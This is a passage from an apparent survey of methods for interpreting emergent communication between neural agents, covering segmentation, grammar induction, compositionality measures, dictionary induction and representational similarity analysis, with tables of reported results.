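The codes' failure on the third criterion matters because only that criterion compares the segments with what they are supposed to mean. The first two only count boundaries and segments, so reassigning the messages among the objects wouldn't change the results. The first two also aren't independent in this design, since settings with more attributes have fewer values. Cutting messages into more segments makes the segments shorter, and there are fewer possible short strings, so a code that meets the first criterion could meet the second as a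 by-product. Unlike the other objectives, the learned prior did make the number of segments depend on the structure of the objects, but this is weak evidence that a particular segment stands for a particular value.

Ueda and Taniguchi suggest that the improvement comes from two opposing pressures. The receiver needs a surprising symbol about once per attribute to learn its value, but the penalty favors symbols the receiver can predict. Each word would then start with a surprising symbol and continue with predictable ones. However, the penalty depends only on the total surprisal of the message. Identifying one of 4,096 equally likely objects takes at least 12 bits in every setting, and the objective doesn't favor two bursts of 6 bits over 12 bits spread evenly across the message. Ueda and Taniguchi acknowledge that they can't fully explain why branching entropy doesn't become flat.

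### Words that aren't unbroken strings

Harris's method assumes that a word is an unbroken string. That isn't always true even in human languages. In English, "sing" becomes "sang", so the middle vowel marks the tense. Arabic does this systematically: a verb's consonants carry its basic meaning, and the vowels between them carry grammatical information.

Gilberti and colleagues tested Harris's method on codes whose structure they knew. They also tried byte-pair encoding, which builds segments by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring units. To judge the results, they scored how exclusively a unit's presence in a message went with a single attribute, then divided the score for segments by the score for single symbols. A ratio above 1 means the segments indicate the attributes better than single symbols do.

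| Artificial code | Harris's method | Byte-pair encoding |
|---|---|---|
| One string per value, joined end to end | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| One string per value, interleaved | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Random messages | 3.4 | 8.3 |

Both methods failed on the interleaved code, although it was as regular as the first and receivers learned it equally fast. Both also appeared to succeed on random messages, which had no structure to find. Single symbols in the random code scored only 0.001, so tiny chance associations between segments and attributes produced a high ratio.

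Gilberti and colleagues then tested the methods on 50 small sets of Spanish verb forms and 50 of Arabic ones. The methods found meaningful segments in up to 76 percent of the Spanish sets but in at most 8 percent of the Arabic ones. Arabic words do have meaningful parts, so an emergent code may have them too, even if Harris's method fails to find them.

Emergent codes can have interrupted units too. In one code, repetitions of the symbol e scattered through messages such as eedhedhee and eehedebeb seemed to mark a particular value of the second attribute. Nobody has tested whether the receiver relied on these repetitions.

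Other codes in the study gave better results than those Ueda, Ishii and Miyao found. With three attributes of 16 values each, the average ratio was 3.25 for Harris's method and 1.25 for byte-pair encoding. Single symbols already scored 0.21 in these codes, so the problem with the random code doesn't account for these ratios. But the ratio for Harris's method varied widely across the eight runs, with a standard deviation of 4.31.

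Clearer segments aren't necessarily more meaningful. In some runs, Gilberti and colleagues penalised the sender for using two even-numbered or two odd-numbered symbols in a row, as a crude imitation of sounds that are hard to pronounce together. In a game with attributes of 42, 2 and 3 values, byte-pair encoding then divided messages into an average of 2.3 segments instead of 3.3. But the segments were better guides to the attributes than single symbols in only three of the seven successful codes. The researchers acknowledge that the alternation may simply have made the messages easier to compress.

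### Looking for a grammar

A grammar describes how units combine. For the code with dat and mik, three rules are enough:

message → colour shape

colour → dat | mik

shape → tam | kod

The vertical bar means "or". For four messages, this grammar is hardly shorter than a list. But with 64 colours and 64 shapes, a list would have 4,096 entries, while the grammar would have 128 words and one rule for combining them.

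van der Wal and colleagues used this kind of saving to look for grammars in emergent codes, with methods developed for human languages. In the first stage, a parser groups neighbouring symbols into nested brackets. They tried two: CCL, a statistical parser from 2007, and DIORA, a neural network. In the second stage, an algorithm called Bayesian Model Merging gives every group its own label, then merges labels when this reduces the total description length:

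length of the grammar − Σ log₂ P(message | grammar)

The first part is the number of bits needed to write down the rules, and the second is the number needed to specify the messages once the rules are known. A grammar that allows any string is very short, but each message then takes many bits to specify. A grammar that lists every message is long, but each message then takes fewer bits. The best grammar is the one with the smallest total.

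The researchers tested the method on messages from simple grammars they had written before applying it to emergent codes. It recovered all the word classes and the way they combined when it used CCL, but found only half the classes in the most complex grammar when it used DIORA, so the results from CCL are more trustworthy.

In the game, the sender saw an image of an object with one of three shapes, three colours and two sizes, and the receiver had to pick the matching image out of four. Messages could be up to 3, 5 or 10 symbols long, and the alphabet had 6, 13 or 27 symbols. The researchers trained agents three times for each of the nine combinations, and accuracy was always at least 95 percent. They collected the distinct messages for 40,000 test images, induced a grammar from 90 percent of these messages, and checked whether it accepted the rest. A good grammar should accept new messages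 from the same code but reject random strings.

Messages of 3 or 5 symbols showed almost no grammatical structure. The grammars induced from them accepted every random string of the right length and didn't differ significantly from grammars induced from shuffled or random messages. For three-symbol messages, the grammar often allowed any symbol in each of the three positions. This isn't surprising in the smallest setting, where the agents used between 157 and 181 of the 216 possible messages, leaving little for a grammar to exclude.

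The codes with ten symbols per message had more structure. The first three columns of figures give the grammar's length in thousands of bits, and the last two give the share of strings that the emergent code's grammar accepted.

| Alphabet size | Emergent code | Shuffled | Random | New messages accepted | Random strings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 72 | 290 | 100% | 78% |
| 13 | 93 | 560 | 1,600 | 98% | 3% |
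| 27 | 140 | 1,400 | 2,200 | 96% | 1% |

The emergent codes needed significantly shorter grammars than both controls, which were shuffled messages and random messages. Their advantage over shuffled messages is evidence that order matters. The difference between the two controls comes from how often symbols occur and which ones occur together.

Judging the grammars only by how briefly they described the messages would have been misleading. With 13 symbols, the grammar for random strings described each message in little more than half the length needed by the grammar for the emergent code. It did so by memorising the strings, and it accepted no new ones.

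The emergent codes were still far less orderly than a simple grammar. One of the researchers' own grammars, with 27 symbols and 52,488 possible messages, took less than 1,000 bits to describe, compared with 140,000 for the emergent codes with the same alphabet. Almost every word class that the method found in those codes contained a single symbol, so the codes had nothing like nouns or verbs, whose members can replace one another. The codes also had almost no recursive rules, in which a unit can contain another of the same kind. The agents had little need for such rules because they had only 18 kinds of object to talk about.

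It's also unclear what the structure represents. In the games with ten symbols and the two larger alphabets, the agents produced more than 8,000 distinct messages for those 18 kinds of object. The messages must have varied with something besides shape, colour and size, perhaps the object's position in the image, which was irrelevant to the task. A grammar could describe that variation well without capturing anything the receiver needed.

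The shape of the induced grammars is weaker evidence than their length. CCL mostly produced lopsided trees, in which each bracket adds one symbol to the next, while DIORA's trees were more varied. CCL has a built-in preference for lopsided trees because they are common in human languages, so this result may reflect the parser rather than the code. The amount of data also matters. When van der Wal and colleagues drew samples from a code with 27 symbols, the grammar became shorter than a plain list of the messages only with more than 2,000 draws. A few hundred messages from such a code would probably have been too few for this method to reveal anything.

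Since the symbols didn't form classes, van der Wal and colleagues suggested that the symbols may be more like letters than words, and that researchers could group them into larger units before looking for a grammar. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) argues that this grouping is essential. It compares looking for a grammar of raw symbols to trying to work out the grammatical role of the letter C in English.

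## Which parts of a message go with which meanings?

Segmentation and grammar induction use only the messages, so they can't show what any part of a code means. To learn that, a reader has to compare parts of messages with properties of the inputs. The reader may find no match, because agents can solve a task without giving any attribute its own name.

### Codes that don't name attributes

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested when networks would name attributes separately. Its game has two agents and 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as filled or dotted. The answerer sees an object. The questioner can't see it, but is told which two of its attributes to name. The agents take turns sending single symbols, two each, and then the questioner guesses. The researchers trained the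 agents on 80 percent of the objects and tested them on the rest.

The agents mastered the game in all three versions, but they did very differently on new objects.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer has memory | Both attributes right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% | 94.9% |

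With 64 symbols, the answerer ignored the questions and gave every object its own symbol, which left it without a symbol for a new object. The middle version had exactly enough symbols to give each attribute and each value its own, but the agents didn't use them that way. The questioner described its whole task with its first symbol. The answerer used its two symbols jointly to pick out one of 16 pairs of values, and neither symbol stood for a particular colour or shape.

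The agents named attributes only when the answerer had four symbols and forgot everything between turns. In that version, the questioner sent Y to ask for the shape, X for the colour and Z for the style. For a red filled square, the answerer replied 2 (square) to Y and 4 (red) to X. Kottur and colleagues concluded that agents have to be coaxed into such codes by restrictions on how they communicate. Their results show clearly that a code can work without naming attributes. The results are weaker evidence about what makes agents name attributes, because the last version changed the vocabulary and the memory at once, and a fifth of 64 objects is only about 13.

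Even the last code would look poor to an analyst who counted answers and ignored the questions, because the answer 2 means square after Y, purple after X and filled after Z. If all three questions are equally common, an answer carries 2 bits about the colour when the question was X, but only about 0.2 bits when the analyst pools all the questions.

### Synonymy and ambiguity

In an ideal dictionary, each meaning has one form and each form has one meaning. Two conditional entropies measure how far a code departs from this. If V is the value of an attribute and S is a symbol, then

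H(S|V) measures synonymy, and H(V|S) measures ambiguity

Suppose a sender uses A and B equally often for red and always uses C for blue, and the two colours are equally common. The synonymy is (1/2) × 1 + (1/2) × 0 = 0.5 bits. The ambiguity is zero, so the receiver can always tell the colour.

The results depend on which units go into the formulas. In the positional code for eight objects, where each symbol stands for one attribute, whole messages have 2 bits of entropy once the colour is known. Those 2 bits come from differences in shape and size, not from synonymy. Analysts therefore usually look at one symbol at a time. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) does this for meanings and signals that both consist of bits. For each meaning bit, it finds the signal bit that leaves the least uncertainty about it, measured as conditional entropy. It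 then averages these entropies after an adjustment and subtracts the result from 1.

Without the adjustment, the positional code scores 1 because each position shares 1 bit with one attribute and none with the other two. The parity code, whose symbols are xor combinations of the attributes, scores 0 because none of its positions shares information with any single attribute.

### Three measures of compositionality

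The most common measure is topographic similarity. For every pair of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the experimenter calculates the distance between the inputs and the distance between their messages, then takes the Spearman rank correlation over all pairs:

topsim = ρ(d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(mᵢ, mⱼ))

The distance between inputs is often the number of attributes in which they differ. The distance between messages can likewise be the number of positions in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. With these measures, the two distances are always equal in the positional code, so its topographic similarity is 1. For the parity code it is about −0.79. In that code, changing only an object's shape changes all three symbols, while changing all three attributes changes only the last symbol. Randomly assigned codes average 0, so a value this far below zero is also evidence of structure, but a permutation test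 for high values alone would miss it.

Most studies use edit distance instead, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into another. This can lower a perfect code's score. Turning 010 into 101 takes only two edits, dropping the first 0 and adding a 1 at the end, although all three attributes differ. This one pair lowers the positional code's score to 0.98. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) accounts for this by reporting topographic similarity as a fraction of what a perfect code scores on the same objects.

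Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, argued that topographic similarity reveals little about how a code combines its parts, and added two more specific measures. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message is informative about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ)

Here L is the number of positions, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, a₁ is the attribute that shares the most information with sⱼ, and a₂ is the attribute that shares the next most. Positions where the symbol never changes don't count. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) has the same form, but replaces sⱼ with the number of times a given symbol appears in the message, and averages over the alphabet. It suits codes in which order doesn't matter, just as "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats".

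| | Positional code | Parity code |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity (Hamming distance) | 1 | −0.79 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0 | 0.38 |

The codes rank in the opposite order in the last row. In the parity code, the number of 1s is even exactly when the object is a circle, so this count carries 1 bit about shape and only 0.31 bits about each of the other attributes. In the positional code, the count carries 0.31 bits about every attribute, so the difference is zero. This is because a symbol's meaning in the positional code depends on its position, which bag-of-symbols disentanglement ignores.

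Chaabouni and colleagues built small languages that show a similar disagreement. Two had the same topographic similarity, 0.75, but one scored 0.79 for positional disentanglement and 0.13 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement, while the other scored 0.43 and 1. Across the codes their agents developed, topographic similarity and positional disentanglement had a rank correlation of only 0.08. Two studies that each report a different measure as "compositionality" could therefore rank the same codes quite differently.

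Missing information also doesn't lower the score on either disentanglement measure. A sender that transmitted only the colour, as 000 for red and 111 for blue, would score 1 on both. The scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the agents succeed at their task.

None of these measures covers everything philosophers and linguists call compositional. Kharitonov and Baroni point out that the standard definition, on which the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them, is so general that even very opaque codes satisfy it. The parity code arguably does, because fixed rules recover every attribute from the three symbols. Kharitonov and Baroni use "naïve compositionality" for the narrower property that symbols denote different elements of the input without depending on one another. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*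 (2020) describes another measure of this property, context independence, which compares single symbols with single concepts.

### Does a code need to be compositional to handle new inputs?

People can understand "purple giraffe" the first time they hear it because they know both words. Agents would seem to need a compositional code to do the same, and Kottur and colleagues' results fit that idea. Chaabouni and colleagues tested the idea on many more codes.

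Their sender described an object with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 values, and the receiver had to reconstruct all of them. They held back 10 percent of the combinations for testing and analysed only the runs in which agents got more than 99.9 percent of the training objects right. Agents handled new combinations almost perfectly when there were enough possible inputs (the rank correlation between the number of inputs and test accuracy was 0.86). Even with the number of objects fixed at 10,000, test accuracy fell from 92.7 to 66.7 to 22.8 percent as the number of values per attribute rose from 100 to 140 to 200 and each value occurred with a smaller share of the others. These findings cast doubt on negative results from small worlds such as the one with 64 objects.

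Compositionality had little visible relationship to test accuracy. Chaabouni and colleagues compared the three measures with test accuracy in 141 settings and found a significant correlation in only four, which is about what chance would produce. With ten runs per setting, a rank correlation had to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the level they used, so these tests could detect only strong relationships. But individual codes support the same conclusion. With two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols, codes with more than 98 percent test accuracy had positional disentanglement ranging from 0.02 to 0.72.

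The researchers looked closely at two of these codes. With each one, the agents got more than 99 percent of new combinations right. The table shows how many bits each message position shares with each attribute, out of a possible 6.6.

| | Disentangled code, attribute 1 | Disentangled code, attribute 2 | Entangled code, attribute 1 | Entangled code, attribute 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
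| Position 2 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Position 3 | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

The disentangled code has a positional disentanglement of 0.70. The symbol in position 3 nearly determines the first attribute, and the symbol in position 2 nearly determines the second. The symbol in position 1 resolves the remaining ambiguous cases. When the receiver got messages with only position 3 intact, it named the first attribute correctly 89 percent of the time.

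The entangled code scores only 0.05 and spreads both attributes over all three positions. As in the parity code, no position is specific to one attribute, but each position carries some information by itself. A code that assigned symbols at random to all 10,000 objects would have about 0.8 bits of mutual information between each position and each attribute, because each value occurs only 100 times. The entangled code is well above that, so it has structure, but nobody has been able to describe it in words.

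Compositionality may still help generalisation. Of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90 percent had a test accuracy above 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11 percent for topographic similarity at the same thresholds. Chaabouni and colleagues describe positional disentanglement as sufficient for generalisation, but not necessary. The percentages pool games of very different sizes, so part of the difference may come from which games tend to produce high scores on each measure.

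New receivers also learned compositional codes faster. When the researchers froze the senders and trained new receivers on their messages, the rank correlation between learning speed and positional disentanglement was 0.87 for receivers with the same design as the original and 0.35 for receivers with a different design. These receivers had to recover the attributes themselves, a task that favours a plain code. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment with hand-written codes, the advantage reversed when the network had to recover sums and differences.

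Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, dispute the main conclusion. They argue from modified versions of the experiments that compositionality does seem essential for generalisation when the test uses a proper dataset. The dispute is partly about how new a test item has to be. In the game with 100 values per attribute, a receiver had already encountered each value combined with about 90 others, so it had plenty of data to learn an entangled code from.

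Agents' success on new inputs doesn't guarantee that their code has a simple dictionary.

### Building a dictionary

A compositionality score summarises a whole code. Other methods try to list which forms go with which meanings.

Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, used normalised pointwise mutual information, which linguists use to find words that tend to occur together. For a form f and a meaning m,

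NPMI(f, m) = log[p(f, m) / (p(f) p(m))] / (−log p(f, m))

It is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. For red and a 0 in first place, it is 1 in the positional code and 0 in the parity code.

In their game, the sender sees five neighbouring numbers from a longer sequence, with the target masked, and sends three symbols. The receiver sees the whole sequence and picks the target from five candidates. Since the sender can't see the target, it has to describe the target's position. One algorithm matched whole messages with meanings, and another matched single symbols and pairs of symbols first with numbers and then with positions. For one pair of agents, the resulting dictionary listed 7 as "the target is two places to the right" and the pair 0, 2 as the number 18, so the message 7, 0, 2 would mean "two places to the right of 18". Only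 about a quarter of agent pairs developed codes with separate parts for numbers and positions.

Lipinski and colleagues then composed new messages from their dictionaries and sent them to the receivers, which would be right 20 percent of the time by guessing. This is a much better check than the strength of an association.

| Dictionary entries used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole messages for targets near either end of the sequence | 90% |
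| Whole messages for a number and its position | 36% |
| Parts for numbers only | 22% |
| Parts for numbers and positions | 30% |

The best pair reached 78 percent with the last kind of dictionary, so some of the entries must be right. But the agents succeeded more than 98 percent of the time, so for most pairs the dictionary missed most of the code. The researchers also set the threshold for including an entry at whichever value gave the highest accuracy, which probably makes the dictionary figures somewhat too high.

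One weakness of the measure is that rare coincidences can get a perfect score. If a form and a meaning each occur once in 1,000 messages and happen to occur in the same one, their NPMI is 1. Ordinary mutual information gives that pair only about 0.01 bits, because it also reflects how often the form and meaning occur.

Mutual information is the basis of CSAR, the algorithm that Boldt and Mortensen present in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*. It looks for morphemes, the smallest parts of a language that have a meaning, such as the "-ed" in "walked". The name stands for count, select, ablate, repeat:

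1. List every unbroken string of symbols in the messages and every combination of labels on the inputs.
2. Count how often each string and each combination occur together.
3. Select the pair with the highest mutual information between two yes-or-no variables: whether the message contains the string, and whether the input has the labels.
4. Add this pair to the dictionary, and delete the string and the labels wherever they occur together.
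5. Repeat with what remains until no strings or labels are left. A pair's score can't rise from one round to the next, which prevents the deletions from creating false associations.

In a code with the messages dattam, datkod, miktam and mikkod, dat means red and kod means square. The string dat has 1 bit of mutual information with red, while d has only 0.31 bits because it also occurs in kod. The shorter strings da and at tie with dat, and CSAR breaks such ties in favour of the longer string. Once it has removed dat and red, only tam and kod remain in the first two messages, with circle and square as their labels. Unlike Harris's method, CSAR finds the segments and their meanings together.

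CSAR does worse on the positional code, where 0 means red only in the first position, because it doesn't track where a string occurs in a message. The best match for a single attribute is between 00 and circle, with 0.55 bits of mutual information, because two neighbouring 0s always include the middle symbol. No string has more than 0.19 bits with either colour. Boldt and Mortensen note that the algorithm could use patterns that include a symbol's position, but the search would be much larger.

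Because nobody knows the true dictionary of an emergent code, CSAR was tested on artificial codes with known dictionaries, made harder with synonyms, ambiguous forms, meaningless filler and random word order. CSAR recovered the dictionaries much better than two algorithms that align words for machine translation. Most of its errors were one symbol or label too many or too few. It did worst with small samples, with forms that shared symbols and with forms that expressed several meanings at once. Emergent codes may well contain both kinds of form.

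CSAR's results on human language were mostly sensible. It learned from English words that "ed" at the end marks the past tense. Given image captions and lists of the objects in each picture, it matched "cat" with cat, "stop sign" with stop sign and "skier" with a person and skis. Further down its list of matches, it paired "bride" with a dining table and a tie, which often appear in wedding photographs.

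Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to five emergent codes, each from a different game. In two of the games, the sender sees a list of attributes. In the other three, it sees images of coloured shapes and, depending on the game, has to identify a single image, a set of images with something in common, or a concept that the receiver must recognise in different images.

| Game | Dictionary entries | Symbols per entry | Labels per entry | Synonymy (bits) | Ambiguity (bits) | Topographic similarity |
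|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attributes with four values | 223 | 3.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Eight yes-or-no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Single image | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Set of images | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

Many entries consist of more than one symbol, so we can't safely assume that each symbol is a word. Synonymy is more common than ambiguity in every game. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this to the training objective, which penalises ambiguity because it confuses the receiver but doesn't penalise synonymy. They interpret the low number of labels per entry as a sign of some compositionality.

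The size of the dictionaries is a reason to be cautious about that. An ideal dictionary for four attributes with four values each has 16 entries, and a plain list of all the objects has 256. CSAR's dictionary has 223 entries, so it is nearly as long as that list. Some entries are much more common than others, but their entropy is still 6.81 bits, the same as for about 112 equally common entries. Either the code is this irregular, or CSAR has split regular forms into fragments. CSAR never revises an early choice, so one wrong entry can lead to others. Running it again after shuffling which message goes with which object would show how many such entries arise by chance.

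*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes another approach, an algorithm that looks for exact rules. It groups the messages by the value of an attribute and looks for positions where all the messages in a group have the same symbol. If several positions qualify, it records the combination. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in every group. In the positional code, all four messages for red objects start with 0 and all four for blue objects start with 1, which gives a rule. In the parity code, no position is constant for any colour, shape or size.

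The algorithm was applied to images of two simple shapes placed next to or above each other. In one experiment, seven of the ten positions in the messages never changed. The other three followed rules about the shapes, such as 10, 10, 10 for two different filled shapes, but had no rule for where the shapes were in relation to each other. This missing rule may be one reason the agents identified the right image only 24 percent of the time.

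With photographs of people, animals and round objects, the agents were right about 95 percent of the time, and the algorithm found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. But topographic similarity was close to zero, and in at least one code each rule was a long string of symbols that went with a single attribute value, such as skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not work well on codes like this, which have no separate parts. Requiring all messages to agree also means that a single exception hides a real rule in a large group, while the messages in a small group may all agree by chance. If a position holds one of two symbols at random, four messages will agree there one time in eight.

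### When a meaning has no place of its own

Most of these methods work best when each value has its own symbol or string, preferably in a fixed place. Human languages often work differently. The Spanish verb ending "-amos" expresses first person, plural and present tense together, and no part of it stands for just one of these. Linguists call this fusion. Gilberti and colleagues argue that the usual measures are too simple because they favour codes with consistent symbols in a consistent order.

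Fusing two attributes into one symbol lowers positional disentanglement. Suppose a sender uses A, B, C and D for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, followed by a symbol for size. The first symbol scores 0 because it carries as much information about colour as about shape (1 bit each). The size symbol scores 1, so the average is 0.5. If the analyst treats colour and shape as one attribute with four values, the same code scores 1.

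Gilberti and colleagues compared several artificial codes. They also measured how many passes through the data a new receiver needed to learn each one.

| Artificial code | Topographic similarity | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One string per value, joined end to end | 0.63 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| One string per value, interleaved | 0.62 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| Strings of varying length | 0.45 | 0.09 | 10.0 |
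| Two attributes fused | 0.24 | 0.13 | 29.1 |
| Random messages | 0.00 | 0.00 | More than 100 |

The first four codes are all regular, but their topographic similarity ranges from 0.63 down to 0.24. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement is low for all of them because values share the same small alphabet, much as English words share letters. A low score is therefore not good evidence that a code lacks rules. Topographic similarity can still detect regularity when symbols are scattered but stay in order, as in the interleaved code, although segmentation methods fail on such codes. The fused code's low score reflects a real difference, since it was harder to learn than the other regular codes, but receivers still learned it far faster than the random one.

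To detect fusion, Gilberti and colleagues combined each pair of attributes into one, recalculated topographic similarity and kept the highest result. This raised the score by 0.18 for the fused code and lowered it for the unfused codes. The change was small in emergent codes, where the average for each setting ranged from a drop of 0.07 (three attributes of 16 values each) to a rise of 0.04 (four attributes of 42, 2, 2 and 2 values).

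In six of eight codes with attributes of 42, 2 and 3 values, the best pair to combine was the two small attributes. Gilberti and colleagues compare this with human languages, which often fuse grammatical properties such as tense and person with each other but seldom with the root of the word ("went", which fuses "go" with the past tense, is an exception). The measure may explain part of this result. Combining two attributes changes the distance between two objects only if the objects differ in both. About a third of object pairs differ in both small attributes, but about half or more differ in both when one of the attributes has 42 values. Combining the small attributes would therefore tend to worsen the score least, even in a code without fusion.

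### Labels limit what a reader can find

Even a perfect method for matching forms with meanings needs the analyst to supply a list of possible meanings. The two codes for eight objects show how much the matches depend on this list.

Suppose the analyst described each object by three other yes-or-no properties instead of colour, shape and size. The first is whether the object is a red circle or a blue square. The other two combine the original attributes in the same ways as the remaining symbols of the parity code. These properties identify every object just as well. Each symbol of the parity code now stands for one property, so its topographic similarity and positional disentanglement are both 1. The positional code scores −0.79 and 0 on the same measures. Relabelling the objects changes the scores, even though the objects and messages stay the same.

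Vanderplaetse and colleagues partly address this by adding "hyperattributes", which are properties derived from the basic ones. Their rule for two different filled shapes depended on one of these, "both shapes are filled". With a hyperattribute for "red circle or blue square", their algorithm would find a rule in the parity code too. But someone has to think of the property first. Eight objects can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the number grows quickly with more objects. Trying every split would make chance matches much more likely.

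The other dictionary methods depend on labels in the same way. Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that CSAR assumes someone has already broken the inputs down into meanings. Lipinski and colleagues wanted to find spatial references without labels, but their algorithm counts categories they had defined themselves, such as "one place to the left of the target". *CtD* (2026) uses a set of measures that compare messages with phrases in human language. One of them, Concept Best Matching, pairs each symbol with at most one concept from a list and scores the best overall pairing. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026), in *EmCom-Diffusion*, point out that a message earns no credit for anything it conveys about an image beyond such a list.

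They propose a test that doesn't need labels. They take a network that generates images from text, retrain it on pairs of images and emergent messages, and have it reconstruct new images from the messages alone. When they measured how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, using a vision network trained without any language, the average similarity was 0.25 for an emergent code, 0.02 for random messages and 0.44 for captions written by people. The emergent code therefore conveyed more about the images than chance would explain.

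This method doesn't need a list of concepts, but the network that measures similarity has biases, and the image generator can add plausible details that weren't in the message. The score also applies only to whole messages, so to find out which symbol made the difference, an analyst would have to change one symbol at a time, compare the images, and describe the differences in words.

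## Do the messages show what the agents represent?

Agents may reliably use a symbol for pictures labelled "dog" because they recognise dogs, or because they respond to something else those pictures tend to share. When the inputs are lists of attributes, agents have little to respond to besides those attributes. Photographs also differ in colour, texture and brightness, and any of these may be easier to use than the object itself.

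### Two games with photographs

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the agents of Lazaridou and colleagues to find out how they represent the pictures. In the same-image game, both agents get the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. In the different-image game, the receiver gets different photographs of a beaver and a bayonet. Lazaridou and colleagues had designed this version to encourage symbols for categories, since the agents can't rely on details that only one of them sees.

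A vision network already trained to recognise objects turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and each agent converts that list into its own internal representation. The sender converts both pictures, compares them and picks one of 100 symbols. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained 100 pairs of agents on each game and counted a pair as successful if it won at least 80 percent of rounds. By that standard, 96 pairs succeeded in the same-image game but only 19 in the different-image game.

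To compare the representations, the researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. Two networks may represent the same picture with lists of different lengths, so the lists can't be compared directly. RSA instead asks whether the two networks find the same pairs of pictures similar:

RSA = ρ(sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), sim(bᵢ, bⱼ))

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two representations of picture i, and sim is the cosine similarity. ρ is the rank correlation over all pairs, as in topographic similarity.

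Suppose the input lists for two dogs have a similarity of 0.8, and the lists for each dog and a telephone have similarities of only 0.1 and 0.2. If both agents have a similarity of 0.1 for the two dogs, and 0.9 and 0.7 for each dog and the telephone, they both represent each dog as more like the telephone than like the other dog. Their RSA score with each other is still 1, while each agent's score with the input is −1.

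Something milder happened in the experiment.

| | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-image game, successful runs | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same-image game, failed runs | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different-image game, successful runs | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different-image game, failed runs | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The agents' representations became more like each other and less like the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected successful agents' representations to stay close to the input, because the vision network's lists already separate the categories well.

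Pictures of the same thing became less alike in the sender's representation. In the input, such pairs were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, but in the sender's representation the difference was only 0.57 (1.07 in the different-image game). The similarity of two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results do not fit the harmless explanation that the agents had stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it, which should have made pictures of the same thing more alike.

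A low RSA score doesn't prove that information about categories is gone, though. If one network represented the eight objects by the positional code and another by the parity code, their RSA score would be −0.79, although both codes identify every object. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) gives a similar example of two networks that compute the same xor function but have negatively correlated similarities. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show more generally that equally good representations can have quite different similarity structures. The drift therefore shows that the agents rearranged their representations of the pictures, but other evidence is needed to show what they were responding to.

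### Communicating about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced each photograph's list of numbers with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. These inputs depict no objects, so agents that relied on recognising objects should have to guess. The table shows the percentage of games won, where guessing wins 50 percent.

| Trained on | Same images | Different images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
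| Same images | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different images | 98 | 83 | 87 |

Agents trained only on photographs did almost as well on noise, and those from the different-image game did slightly better on noise than on their own task. The agents must have been comparing something that random lists of numbers also have. For instance, the sender could use one symbol for "the target has the larger value in dimension 12" and another for "the smaller value", which works for any two lists. *Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) describes this kind of code as a hash, a short fingerprint that helps pick out an image without conveying what is in it.

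This seriously weakens the case that the symbols name objects, because success on photographs is no longer evidence for it. But the symbols may still be related to objects. A network that recognises animals will still score a random list higher for either "beaver" or "bayonet", and if the receiver scores it the same way, the two agents can succeed on noise even if their symbols name categories. The agents also reached 83 percent in the different-image game, where they had no photograph in common, so whatever they compared must at least have been correlated with category.

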